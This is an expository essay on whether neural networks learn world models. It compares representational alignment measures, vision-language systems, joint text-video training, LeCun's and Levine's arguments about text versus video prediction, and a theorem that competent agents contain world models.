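Alignment measures how similar networks are to each other, so two networks can match without either representing the world accurately. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models scored 0.864 on CKA with one another, while trained ones scored 0.612. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared design and inputs.

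Two networks' representations can also match well when both leave out the information a prediction depends on. For example, if neither network represented how far a box overhangs a desk, both could place the two frames of a Flip Test pair next to each other. They would get a perfect score for agreement, even though neither could predict which box falls.

The derivation by Huh and colleagues has the same limitation. The PMI of two events is the same whichever comes first. If a network's inner products matched PMI perfectly, they would show that falling and breaking go together but not that the fall comes first. PMI computed from words or pixels is also a surface statistic. Networks trained on different data could therefore converge because the world produces similar surface statistics in text and images, without any of them modelling how one state leads to the next.

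Zhu and colleagues found signs of this when they tested word order. Their synthetic clips showed shapes appearing one after another, with captions such as "A red circle appears after a blue circle". The language models tended to place this caption nearest to "A blue circle appears after a red circle", which uses the same words but reverses the events. They placed it further from "A blue circle appears before a red circle", which means the same as the original. Putting the events in the wrong order in captions of real videos lowered alignment only modestly, though the drop was largest for the video models that had aligned best.

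A low score is also ambiguous, because two networks can represent the same information differently. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", and another network might represent them as black or white. Both representations would specify the whole board, given whose turn it is. But "mine" and "yours" swap every turn, so the two networks could differ in which positions they represent as similar, even if they predicted the same legal moves.

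Alignment scores would be more informative about world models if researchers compared the networks on minimal pairs, which are nearly identical scenes with different outcomes, and ended each clip and its description just before the outcome. To score well, both networks would have to represent a box that is about to fall as more similar to other things about to fall than to a nearly identical box that will stay put. Existing scores are better evidence that a fairly simple map can connect two separately trained networks, as researchers have done by training small maps from vision models into language models.

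## Does the original modality matter once a model is connected to language?

Researchers connect vision with language in three main ways. They train a map that turns a vision network's output into input for a language model, train one network on text and video together from the start, or use text prompts to steer a video generator.

If modality made no difference, good networks would learn the same world model but encode it differently. A simple map should then carry everything the vision network represents over to the language model, which should be able to answer any question about a scene that the vision network has the information to answer. If the language model can't answer such a question, the vision network may never have represented the relevant information, the map may have dropped it, or the language model may have received it but not used it.

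### Joining two finished networks

An early system, described in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021), kept a language model fixed and trained a vision network to produce input that the model could use. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, set a stricter test by keeping both networks fixed and training only a linear map between them. The language model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and learned only from text. For each picture, the image network CLIP produces 144 vectors of 3,072 numbers. The map P turns each vector x into

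e = Px

where e has 4,096 numbers, the size of the vector that GPT-J uses for a token. GPT-J therefore receives 144 extra "words" that are in no vocabulary, followed by "A picture of", and continues with a caption. Training adjusts P to make the real captions more probable.

The joined networks described pictures and answered questions about them roughly as well as systems in which training also changed the image network or the language model. But a caption may include details that don't come from the picture. Merullo and colleagues point out that GPT-J may add "building a sandcastle" after "the beach" because the two phrases often appear together in text.

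They also compared three image networks. CLIP learned from captions, NFRN50 from object labels, and BEIT from pictures alone, by filling in hidden parts. All three conveyed visual properties equally well, such as whether an animal is large or small, but BEIT was worse at conveying which animal it was, for example a hippo or an elephant.

The linear map is probably not the cause, because a map from BEIT's 1,024-number vectors to 4,096 numbers can be reversible and so need not lose information. A more likely explanation is that BEIT's vectors separated hippos from elephants less clearly because it was trained without labels or captions, which teach a network which visual differences people have names for. If so, the networks that connected best to language were those that had already learned from it.

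V-JEPA 2, the latent predictor whose activations reveal impossible events, learned from video without any language. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) joined it to a language model in *V-JEPA 2*, and the combined system could answer questions about videos. The combination needed further training on paired video and text, so the two networks may not have shared a code beforehand. Still, the result shows that a video network trained without captions can later be useful to a language model.

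Tests of the V-JEPA 2 encoder by itself suggest what such a network contributes. The table gives the percentage of items that probes classified correctly. V-JEPA 2 is the one-billion-parameter version, and SigLIP 2 is an image network that learned from captions.

| Test | V-JEPA 2 | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that need several frames to recognise (Something-Something v2) | 75.3 | 49.9 |
| Objects in still pictures (ImageNet) | 84.6 | 88.0 |

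The networks also differ in training data and design, so modality may not explain the whole gap. But we would expect a gap in this direction if video teaches movement and captions teach the names of things. Another test was to predict the action a cook would begin one second after a clip ended. Averaged over kinds of action, the right one was among the top five predictions in 39.7 per cent of cases with a probe on the best version of V-JEPA 2, and in 27.6 per cent with PlausiVL, a system built on a language model with eight times as many parameters.

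### What the language model contributes

Answers about pictures also depend on what the language model learned from text before it was connected to an image network. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained more than a hundred language models on different mixtures of text. They then connected each model to an image network, using a million captioned pictures and 3.5 million instruction examples, and tested it on 16 sets of questions about images.

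Text about how things look helped, but a small amount was enough. Reasoning text, such as code, mathematics and science, kept improving the results until it made up about three quarters of the mixture. When Han and colleagues tried two other image networks, more reasoning text still improved scores on questions that require reasoning. Scores on questions about what a picture shows varied more with the image network, and fell furthest when the researchers removed examples of that kind from the later training with pictures. Han and colleagues conclude that language models acquire visual reasoning mainly from text, and perception mainly from the image network and the later training.

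The effects are small, however. Average accuracy ranged from 30.7 to 32.7 per cent across the 24 mixtures tested. Han and colleagues then trained two larger models on a trillion tokens each, one with a mixture that suited language tasks and one with more reasoning text.

| Questions about images, per cent correct | Mixture suited to language | More reasoning text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (mostly perception) | 46.92 | 49.59 | 2.67 |
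| Reading text and charts (mostly perception) | 21.49 | 23.63 | 2.14 |
| Science and mathematics (mostly reasoning) | 28.35 | 29.02 | 0.67 |
| Space, counting and visual puzzles (mostly reasoning) | 46.31 | 46.59 | 0.28 |

The extra reasoning text helped most with perception, the opposite of what their account predicts. With only one run of each model, both this result and the overall 1.3-point advantage could be due to chance.

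Han and colleagues also used another language model to judge the networks' explanations for their answers. Training on only code-reasoning text, rather than none, raised the share of sound explanations from 4.5 to 9.5 per cent. This is some evidence that reasoning learned from text transfers to pictures, but the judge still rejected about nine in ten explanations. All the tests used still images. The researchers suggest that stories might be the most useful text for understanding video, because stories describe events in order, but they did not test this.

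### What gets lost

Physical plausibility is a good test of the connection because a vision network can represent it even if no caption mentions it. In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) tested nine open vision-language models on simulated clips from GRASP, the collection of possible and impossible events also used with V-JEPA. The models had to judge whether, for example, a ball's movement was plausible. People get about 80 per cent of these clips right, and guessing gives 50 per cent. None of the nine models averaged more than 54 per cent, nor did Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

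Ballout and colleagues then trained probes at several points between the image input and the answer. Probes on the vision encoder were up to 85.0 per cent accurate. Probes on the last layer of the language model were less accurate in all nine models, but still better than chance. The layer that connects the two networks usually lowered accuracy as well.

The gap between 85 and 54 per cent overstates what was lost. The probes had trained on more than 3,000 labelled clips from the same 16 kinds of scene, so they could learn a separate cue for each, while the models received only a question. Comparing one probe with another is fairer, and it showed a consistent decline, but it covered only the language model's final layer, which is mainly used to predict the next word. Plausibility might be easier to read from the middle layers, as it was in V-JEPA 2.

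The same models had little trouble with simpler facts. The largest version of Qwen 2.5 VL averaged 99.7 per cent on questions about an object's colour, shape, movement and direction. One likely reason for the difference is that training the connection rewards a model for passing on whatever helps to predict captions and answers. People often write that a ball is orange but hardly ever that it slowed down as it should. On the harder clips of IntPhys 2, even the probes on the vision encoder did no better than guessing, so the connection had no such information to lose.

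*InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) tested whether multimodal models could infer physical rules from examples, some of which broke the laws the models had learned. Almost all the models did much worse when the examples broke those laws. Further tests suggested that when the examples included written questions and answers, the little the models could infer came largely from the language component. A vision-language model can therefore answer a question about a video correctly for reasons that have little to do with the video.

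Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, tested a wider range of abilities with simulated scenes. They tested perceiving a state separately from predicting the next one, and built wrong answers by changing either the starting state or the action, so that every option looked plausible. Almost all of the 15 models scored close to chance at telling one path of movement from another. Some confused unrelated properties, tending to judge blue objects as moving faster than green ones. The best model, Qwen2-VL, correctly predicted the result of dropping an object 95.3 per cent of the time in one simulator but 59.2 per cent in another. This gap suggests that it wasn't applying a general rule about falling.

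These mistaken predictions did not come mainly from misreading the scene. For four of the models, Gao and colleagues recalculated accuracy using only cases where the model had perceived the starting state correctly. Accuracy on collisions, slides and drops changed by −1.1 to +4.0 percentage points.

Newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, though on only 100 examples per task.

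| Task, per cent correct | Earlier models | Newer models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is larger | 88 | 92–100 | 93 |
| Where an object is, from several views | Below 60 | Up to 70 | Over 90 |
| What the view will be after a driving action | 60 | 81–85 | 98 |

Accuracy in judging how long movements lasted hardly improved. These models are more than a year old, and the more recent Gemini 4 Argon did well on the Flip Test's still frames. The early failures therefore do not establish a limit on systems that connect vision to language, although results on still frames do not show whether the newest models can follow movement.

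### Knowledge of sights without sight

The studies of colours and places in earlier sections found sensory structure in text-only models by probing them. Researchers can also ask a model to make the same judgments as people. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings included how pleasant a word's meaning is, how strongly people experience it through each sense, and how much they use their hands, mouth or feet in dealing with it.

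The models agreed with people most on features that do not depend on the senses, less on sensory features, and least on features tied to body movement. Models that had also trained on images agreed better with people on features related to vision. This is consistent with images providing some information that text lacks, but those models also differed from the others in other ways, so the improvement may not be due to the images. The ratings are also about human experience, so a model could be wrong about how much people associate "cup" with their hands and still predict correctly when a cup will fall.

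People who are blind from birth can learn a lot about how things look. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially on everything except colour.

Colour was the exception, even though it was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best. Their answers suggested that they inferred appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, they judged bats to be like mammals in texture and like birds in shape.

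*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars. They also made similar inferences about invented objects and gave similar explanations.

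This bears on the worry that text leaves out what everyone can see, such as the number of legs on a dog. A learner who hears that an unfamiliar animal is a kind of antelope can infer that it has four legs without being told. The results also suggest that lacking a sense impairs knowledge of arbitrary facts more than knowledge of general principles. But blind people also learn from handling cups, hearing them break, and feeling their own bodies fall, so their success shows that vision is unnecessary for much of this knowledge, but not whether language alone would be enough.

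### One network trained on both

Joining finished networks makes it hard to tell what each kind of data contributed. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, therefore trained a single transformer from scratch on both, so that it didn't inherit knowledge from an existing language model. Their method builds on the one that Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Transfusion* for text and still images. The network predicts the next token of a text, and removes noise from each picture or video frame given whatever came before. Training reduces the sum of the two errors:

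L = L_text + 3 L_vision

In the main comparison, one network was trained on 520 billion tokens of text and others were trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual material. The video was uncaptioned footage at one frame per second.

Only the transformer was trained from scratch. It received each frame through SigLIP 2, the image network that had learned from captions, so language had influenced the visual input before training began. As a check, Tong and colleagues also trained the transformer on raw pixels. That version predicted text slightly better and answered questions about images only a little worse, but it generated poorer images.

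#### Help and harm

The researchers measured text prediction by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 13 means the network is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 13 equally likely tokens. Adding video slightly improved perplexity on web text held back from training. On a second collection, less like the training text, all the mixed networks did a little worse than the text-only one. Captioned pictures did more harm than video, probably because captions are written differently from ordinary text.

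Text helped vision more clearly. With the amount of visual data held constant, each addition of text made the network better at removing noise from pictures and at generating pictures that matched a prompt. Part of the gain in generation may come from understanding the prompt. A network trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of video answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Using plain text in place of the video also gave better results than the questions alone, so the benefit may come from variety as much as from anything specific to video.

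These results don't show whether training on video improved the network's ability to reason in words about physical events. Perplexity is a poor measure of this, because few tokens of web text depend on whether a cup falls. Tong and colleagues could test it by giving the text-only and text-plus-video networks written questions about cups, ramps and collisions. If the network trained on video did better without any pictures, knowledge would have transferred from video to text.

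#### Predicting the next view

They did test whether the network could predict pictures. The network received four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, such as a distance and an angle, and had to generate the next view. To reach a goal shown in a picture, a program had the network generate the results of 120 sequences of movements, then averaged the five sequences whose final views looked most like the goal.

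Training on 50 billion tokens of robot footage plus 50 billion of ordinary video gave more accurate routes than training on 100 billion tokens of robot footage alone. Text and captioned pictures also helped, but less than video. In another experiment, with 200 billion tokens in total, robot footage needed to make up only about 1 per cent of the data. Tong and colleagues conclude that the ability to model the world comes mostly from general training.

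The claim is reasonable for navigation, where the main task is working out how a scene looks from a new position. It is weaker for physics. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so at one frame per second the whole fall can happen between two frames. No one probed the network for a representation of the scene or checked whether its predictions depend on one.

The network could also follow commands in ordinary words, such as "get out of the shadow!", and it produced different views from the same starting frames when the command changed. This is the third kind of connection, in which text steers the video. Tong and colleagues call this ability zero-shot, but it may come partly from their data, which included about 12 million clips paired with descriptions of physical actions. They also show only selected pictures and give no success rate.

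A prompt can supply knowledge that a video generator would not otherwise have used, as the Flip Test showed with prompts that stated the correct outcome. This makes a steerable generator useful, but the person or language model that wrote the prompt has already made the prediction. A command such as "turn left" is a fairer test of the generator because it names an action and the network must predict the result.

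#### Separate parts and different appetites

Tong and colleagues also built versions in which each token passes through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, so that training would determine how much of the network to share. Most experts specialised in text. Experts that handled pictures, or both pictures and text, became more common in the later layers. The model used almost the same experts to describe a picture as to generate one. The trained network therefore keeps some processing separate by modality and merges part of it in later layers, which is evidence against the idea that modality makes no difference once one model handles both text and pictures.

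The two modalities also differ in how much data they need. For language, the best use of ten times more computing power was to increase the data about 3.4 times and the number of parameters about 3 times. For vision, it was to increase the data about 4.3 times and the parameters only 2.3 times. This difference grows with size, so a network of a trillion parameters would need 51 times as much visual data per unit of text as a network of one billion. That figure is extrapolated from much smaller networks, and using experts halved the difference between the two growth rates, but it suggests that a network needs far more video than text to get the full benefit of its size.

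## Why have text predictors gone further than video predictors so far?

The robotics researcher Sergey Levine pointed out in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the idea of building intelligent systems by predicting video is older than that of doing so by predicting text. Yet people now use text predictors to write software and answer questions in almost any field, and use video predictors mostly to make videos. According to *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, language models adapt to new problems with little supervision, but this success has carried over less well to visual tasks.

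A shortage of video does not explain why text predictors have gone further. *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (2024) estimates that YouTube alone has over ten thousand years of footage.

### Copying the mind instead of studying the world

Predicting video has so far not worked as well as predicting text. Levine's essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) begins with a reason to expect that it would. Physicists accept Hooke's law for springs because it is simple and predicts well. By the same reasoning, if an algorithm as simple as next-token prediction produces abilities like those of the human mind, perhaps the mind learns in a similar way. In that case, predicting video should work at least as well as predicting text, since video is closer to what a child takes in.

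Levine argues that language models have gone further than video models because people produced the training text by thinking, so a network that learns to predict it acquires "a crude copy of human cognitive processes". A video network has to learn how to represent objects and causes without such a copy.

The sentence "She put the cup too close to the edge, so it fell" mentions only one object, one relation and one cause out of everything in the kitchen. In the interview, Levine contrasted this with a camera pointed out of a window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A network could improve its predictions by learning how crowds behave or how ice particles move, and a person could spend decades studying the clouds without getting to the pedestrians.

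The philosopher Daniel Rothschild treats AI as an experiment that provides indirect evidence about how biological minds work. If Levine is right, language models provide less of this evidence than we might hope, because a copy can do what the original does without having learned it in the same way.

Levine's account makes two claims, that text contains human reasoning and that it comes already divided into meaningful units. Experiments on board games partly separate these claims and favour the second. Othello-GPT learned the board from legal moves chosen at random, without human reasoning about what to play. In the VideoWorld study, the lists and the pictures of Go games recorded equally expert play, but the network trained on pictures matched the one trained on lists only when it also predicted compact codes. However, human reasoning probably matters more for explaining a joke or planning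 a holiday than for learning the rules of a game.

### What a four-year-old sees

LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, thinks learning from text is a dead end for human-level AI. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he told a conference in June 2026 that real-world data from cameras and other sensors is messier and harder to predict than language, and needs a different approach.

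Yann LeCun's best-known argument compares a language model's training text with what a small child sees. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from the technology news site IT之家, puts a large model's training text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. It puts the child's visual input at about two megabytes per second through the optic nerves, over the roughly 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake.

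text: 20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

vision: 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun estimates that the text used to train a language model and the visual data a young child has taken in each come to about 100 terabytes. The text is nearly everything publicly available on the internet, so there is little more to collect, while the child continues to take in more visual data. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

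The result depends heavily on the assumed data rate per nerve fibre. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version, which assumed ten bytes per second for each of two million fibres. The newer version's two megabytes per second implies only one byte per second for each. The earlier version also used a smaller body of text, and LeCun concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the largest language models. In the newer version, the two amounts are about equal.

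Raw bytes do not measure usable information. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames per second takes up about 187 megabytes per second (1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 3 bytes × 30), but streaming services send less than 1 per cent of that with little visible loss, mainly because each frame is so similar to the last. Text also compresses, but less. A language model with a perplexity of 13 needs an average of log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits per token, about a sixth of the 24 bits that a three-byte token takes up uncompressed.

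Counting compressed bytes would not solve the problem. Static on an untuned television hardly compresses, because each dot is independent of the others, yet it contains nothing to learn. A learner needs regularities that it has not yet picked up and that will hold in new situations. In Le's notes, LeCun makes part of this point, arguing that this kind of learning needs video's redundancy. For example, a network needs many clips of unsupported cups falling to learn that they fall. But nobody knows how to count such regularities in bytes.

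The child also learns from very little language. *AI Learning Efficiency* makes a deliberately high estimate of 100 words per minute for 12 hours a day over four years, or about 105 million words. A language model trains on roughly 200,000 times as many tokens. Something must make up for the difference. It could be sight, but it could also be touch, action, or a better way of learning that evolution has built in. Blind children receive none of the 115 terabytes, yet the studies of blind adults in the previous section suggest that they still learn a great deal about the visible world.

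If the number of bytes determined which predictors did better, the estimate would put video predictors far ahead of text predictors. At two megabytes per second, ten thousand years of YouTube would come to about 630,000 terabytes, over 6,000 times as much as the text. LeCun argues that video predictors are behind because they learn the wrong task.

### The trouble with pixels

Most of the detail in a video is unpredictable. LeCun repeated in July 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, that a network trained to predict pixels produces a blurry average of the possible futures. Diffusion models avoid the blur, but they still have to model the detail. Divide the next frame into what matters, s, and all the other detail, d. The penalty is then

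−log p(s, d) = −log p(s) − log p(d | s)

Suppose a network is predicting a video in which a cup may fall. If both outcomes seem equally likely, whether the cup falls accounts for one bit of the penalty, while the folds of a curtain, the reflections and the grain of the image account for 10,000 bits. Learning to predict the cup perfectly lowers the penalty by one bit, but predicting the other details 1 per cent better lowers it by 100. A 20-token text description at 3.7 bits per token has a total penalty of only 74 bits, so the cup's one bit is a much larger share. A network trained to predict pixels can still learn about the cup, but doing so lowers its penalty very little.

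This version of LeCun's argument fits well with Levine's. Writers leave out the curtain, and LeCun wants the network's encoder to leave it out too. In latent prediction, the encoder can drop d from its summaries, which removes the second term.

However, the objective does not specify which details matter. An encoder that also dropped the cup's overhang would make its summaries easier to predict. The constraints against collapse require the summaries to vary, but differences in the curtain's colour could satisfy them. Whether latent prediction keeps the right information is therefore an empirical question, and the existing comparisons with diffusion models do not answer it.

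Others think pixels are a good target. In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, animajumdar expects video models to win in the short term, despite once finding the case for latent prediction convincing. One reason is that video models have an unambiguous task. The data supply the correct answer, as in next-token prediction, whereas a latent predictor has to learn its own targets. Predicting every pixel for minutes or hours seems extremely hard and unnecessary to animajumdar, but 10 to 20 seconds seems plausible.

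Engineering may explain part of the gap. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Vincent Sitzmann explains that the simple approach to generating video frame by frame quickly degenerates into images that look like noise. His group's method, Diffusion Forcing, combines next-token generation with the diffusion of whole sequences, so a model can keep producing frames without the video degenerating. It was the basis of Oasis, a version of Minecraft that runs inside a video model. Language models could already produce long passages of text before video models had a comparable method.

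Text also has an advantage because a prediction can serve directly as an answer. *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* argues that video could become as general a medium as text. A video generator could answer a question by showing how to do something, guide a robot by producing footage of the finished task, or simulate an environment for an agent to practise in. Veo 3's maze solutions give this some support. But the Flip Test suggests that video models often work out the wrong outcome, and finding uses for their output would not correct those errors.

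### Between the next token and the next state

Next-token prediction and latent prediction are less different than this dispute makes them seem. We can describe a language model as a world model whose state is the text so far and whose only action is to add a token. That makes it a model of texts, which may or may not contain a model of what the texts are about. Several training methods lie between next-token prediction and LeCun's proposal.

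| Training objective | What the network predicts |
|---|---|
| Next token | The token that comes next |
| Multiple tokens | Several upcoming tokens at once |
| Future summary | A compressed description of what follows, such as VideoWorld's codes |
| Next internal state | Its own next state, as well as the next token |
| Latent prediction | Only a learned summary of the missing or future part |

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) is motivated by networks that predict street directions almost perfectly but lack a coherent map. It argues that predicting several tokens at once encourages a network to account for longer-term consequences. It also finds that token targets give limited control over how the network's internal representations change over time, so it adds a constraint on those representations.

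Further down the table, the targets depend less on exact wording or pixels. But the data also determines them less, which makes it harder to tell whether a network has improved or has just made its own task easier. Next-token prediction was the easiest of these methods to scale up because it had fixed targets, an enormous supply of text and an architecture that suited it.

### Does a learner have to act?

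Other researchers think that passive prediction is insufficient, whatever the data. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers should build agents that can make discoveries as people do, instead of filling them with what people already know. Text is a store of what people have discovered, so this argument seems to count against relying on text prediction. People nevertheless often cite the essay in favour of scaling up language models, because it also argues that general methods that exploit computing power work best in the long run.

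*AGI Is Not Multimodal* (Spiegel, 2025) makes the case for interaction, arguing that repairing a car or untying a knot requires an understanding of the physical world that no amount of symbol manipulation can replace. Sweeping a floor, unlike playing Othello, can't be done entirely with pen and paper.

Spiegel suspects that language models rely on a very elaborate grammar. We know that "The fridge is in the apple" is wrong because we know how large fridges and apples are. A network could instead learn a special category for each noun and a rule that apples may be "in" fridges but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every pair of nouns.

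This would be an inefficient solution. A thousand objects form 499,500 pairs, but storing one approximate size for each object would handle most of them with a thousand numbers. Spiegel says a network will probably learn something easier than a world model if that is enough to predict the next token. But here the sizes, which are a small part of a world model, may well be easier to learn than the rules.

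Spiegel also doubts that adding images and video will help much if each has its own encoder and training objective, because the connections between them then have to be restored. He would use one system to perceive text, images and video together, and another to produce every kind of action, including writing.

The best reason to think acting matters is that watching can mislead. Suppose that in a set of clips, people let go of a cup only when it looks stable, so 99 per cent of the released cups stay put. If a robot released cups at random positions near the edge, only half might stay put. A network trained on the clips could predict "stays" for all of the robot's cups and be wrong about half of them. More footage of careful people would not correct this, but footage of careless people would, so the learner may not need to do the experiment itself.

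The supplement to the Physics-IQ study (Motamed, 2026) leaves open whether prediction is enough. It notes that cognitive scientists consider interaction important for developing intuitive physics, while deep learning mostly relies on larger models and datasets, without interaction.

### The theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more precise result, in which a world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action takes the environment from one state to another. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state and chooses its actions deterministically.

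It receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, possibly with alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two opposite goals. For example, a robot that will nudge a cup 100 times, putting it back after each fall, could choose in advance between the goal that the cup falls at most 30 times and the goal that it falls more often. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If we repeat the choice with numbers other than 30, we can estimate how likely a nudge is to make the cup fall from the number at which the robot switches goals.

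Suppose that probability is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.03 if it can handle 501. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit on the error at 51 steps is 0.02, twice the probability. An agent can therefore be very capable and still have a poor model of rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents good only at achieving immediate results need not contain a world model, because they can choose between two actions by determining which is better, without estimating by how much.

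*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. It covers agents that cannot observe everything, and it requires the agent to handle only goals with two alternatives.

The theorem counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's suggestion that an agent can do without a model because the world is its own best model. It applies to any agent that is competent enough, however it was trained, including one that learned everything from text, so it does not support the claim that an agent must learn by acting. It shows only that someone could recover the model from the agent's choices, which is weaker than finding a representation in the agent's activations and showing that the agent uses it.

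The need to act cannot by itself explain why text predictors are ahead, because neither kind of predictor acts while it learns to predict text or frames. It could contribute indirectly, since text often describes people's purposes, actions and results, and many language models later train on tasks such as coding, where they get feedback on whether their attempts work.

Levine thinks a purpose also helps a learner decide what to notice. Someone who watches sport for a year and only then learns that they have to play tennis will have missed much of what they needed. But he does not think acting replaces prediction. His company's robot models start from a vision-language model, and adding web data to their training helps them generalise. He roughly estimates that the company's robot dataset was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used for multimodal training.

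### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the effect of human thought from the effect of the data's format by simulating a house full of objects that slide, fall and break, and training similar networks on four records of it.

| | Without human thought | With human thought |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Automatic logs of every object's position | People's written accounts of what happened and why |
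| Pixels | Footage of the same events | Pictures of the pages of those accounts |

If Levine is right that copying human thought matters most, both networks in the right-hand column should reason better, even the one that predicts pictures of pages. If ready-made units matter most, both networks in the top row should do better. Comparing written answers with generated clips would be unfair, so the networks should be compared on how well they help a robot choose what to do. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) ranks usefulness for decisions highest among its four levels of evidence for claims about world models.

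Researchers could test LeCun's objection to predicting pixels by training two networks on the same footage, one to predict pixels and the other to predict summaries. If predicting pixels is the problem, the network that predicts summaries should catch up with the networks trained on symbols. They could test his argument about the amount of data by comparing the effects of higher resolution and more varied footage. Doubling the resolution of every clip quadruples the raw bytes without adding any events, while filming more kinds of event adds both bytes and events. The experiments on simulated balls already suggest that the variety of the data matters more than the amount.

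To test whether acting matters, researchers could train three networks. The first would choose which objects to push and learn from the results, the second would learn from recordings of pushes that a different network had chosen, and the third would learn from ordinary footage of people. If the first two did equally well and both beat the third, learners would need to see the results of experiments but not carry them out themselves. If the first did best, choosing its own experiments would have taught it something that the recordings did not.
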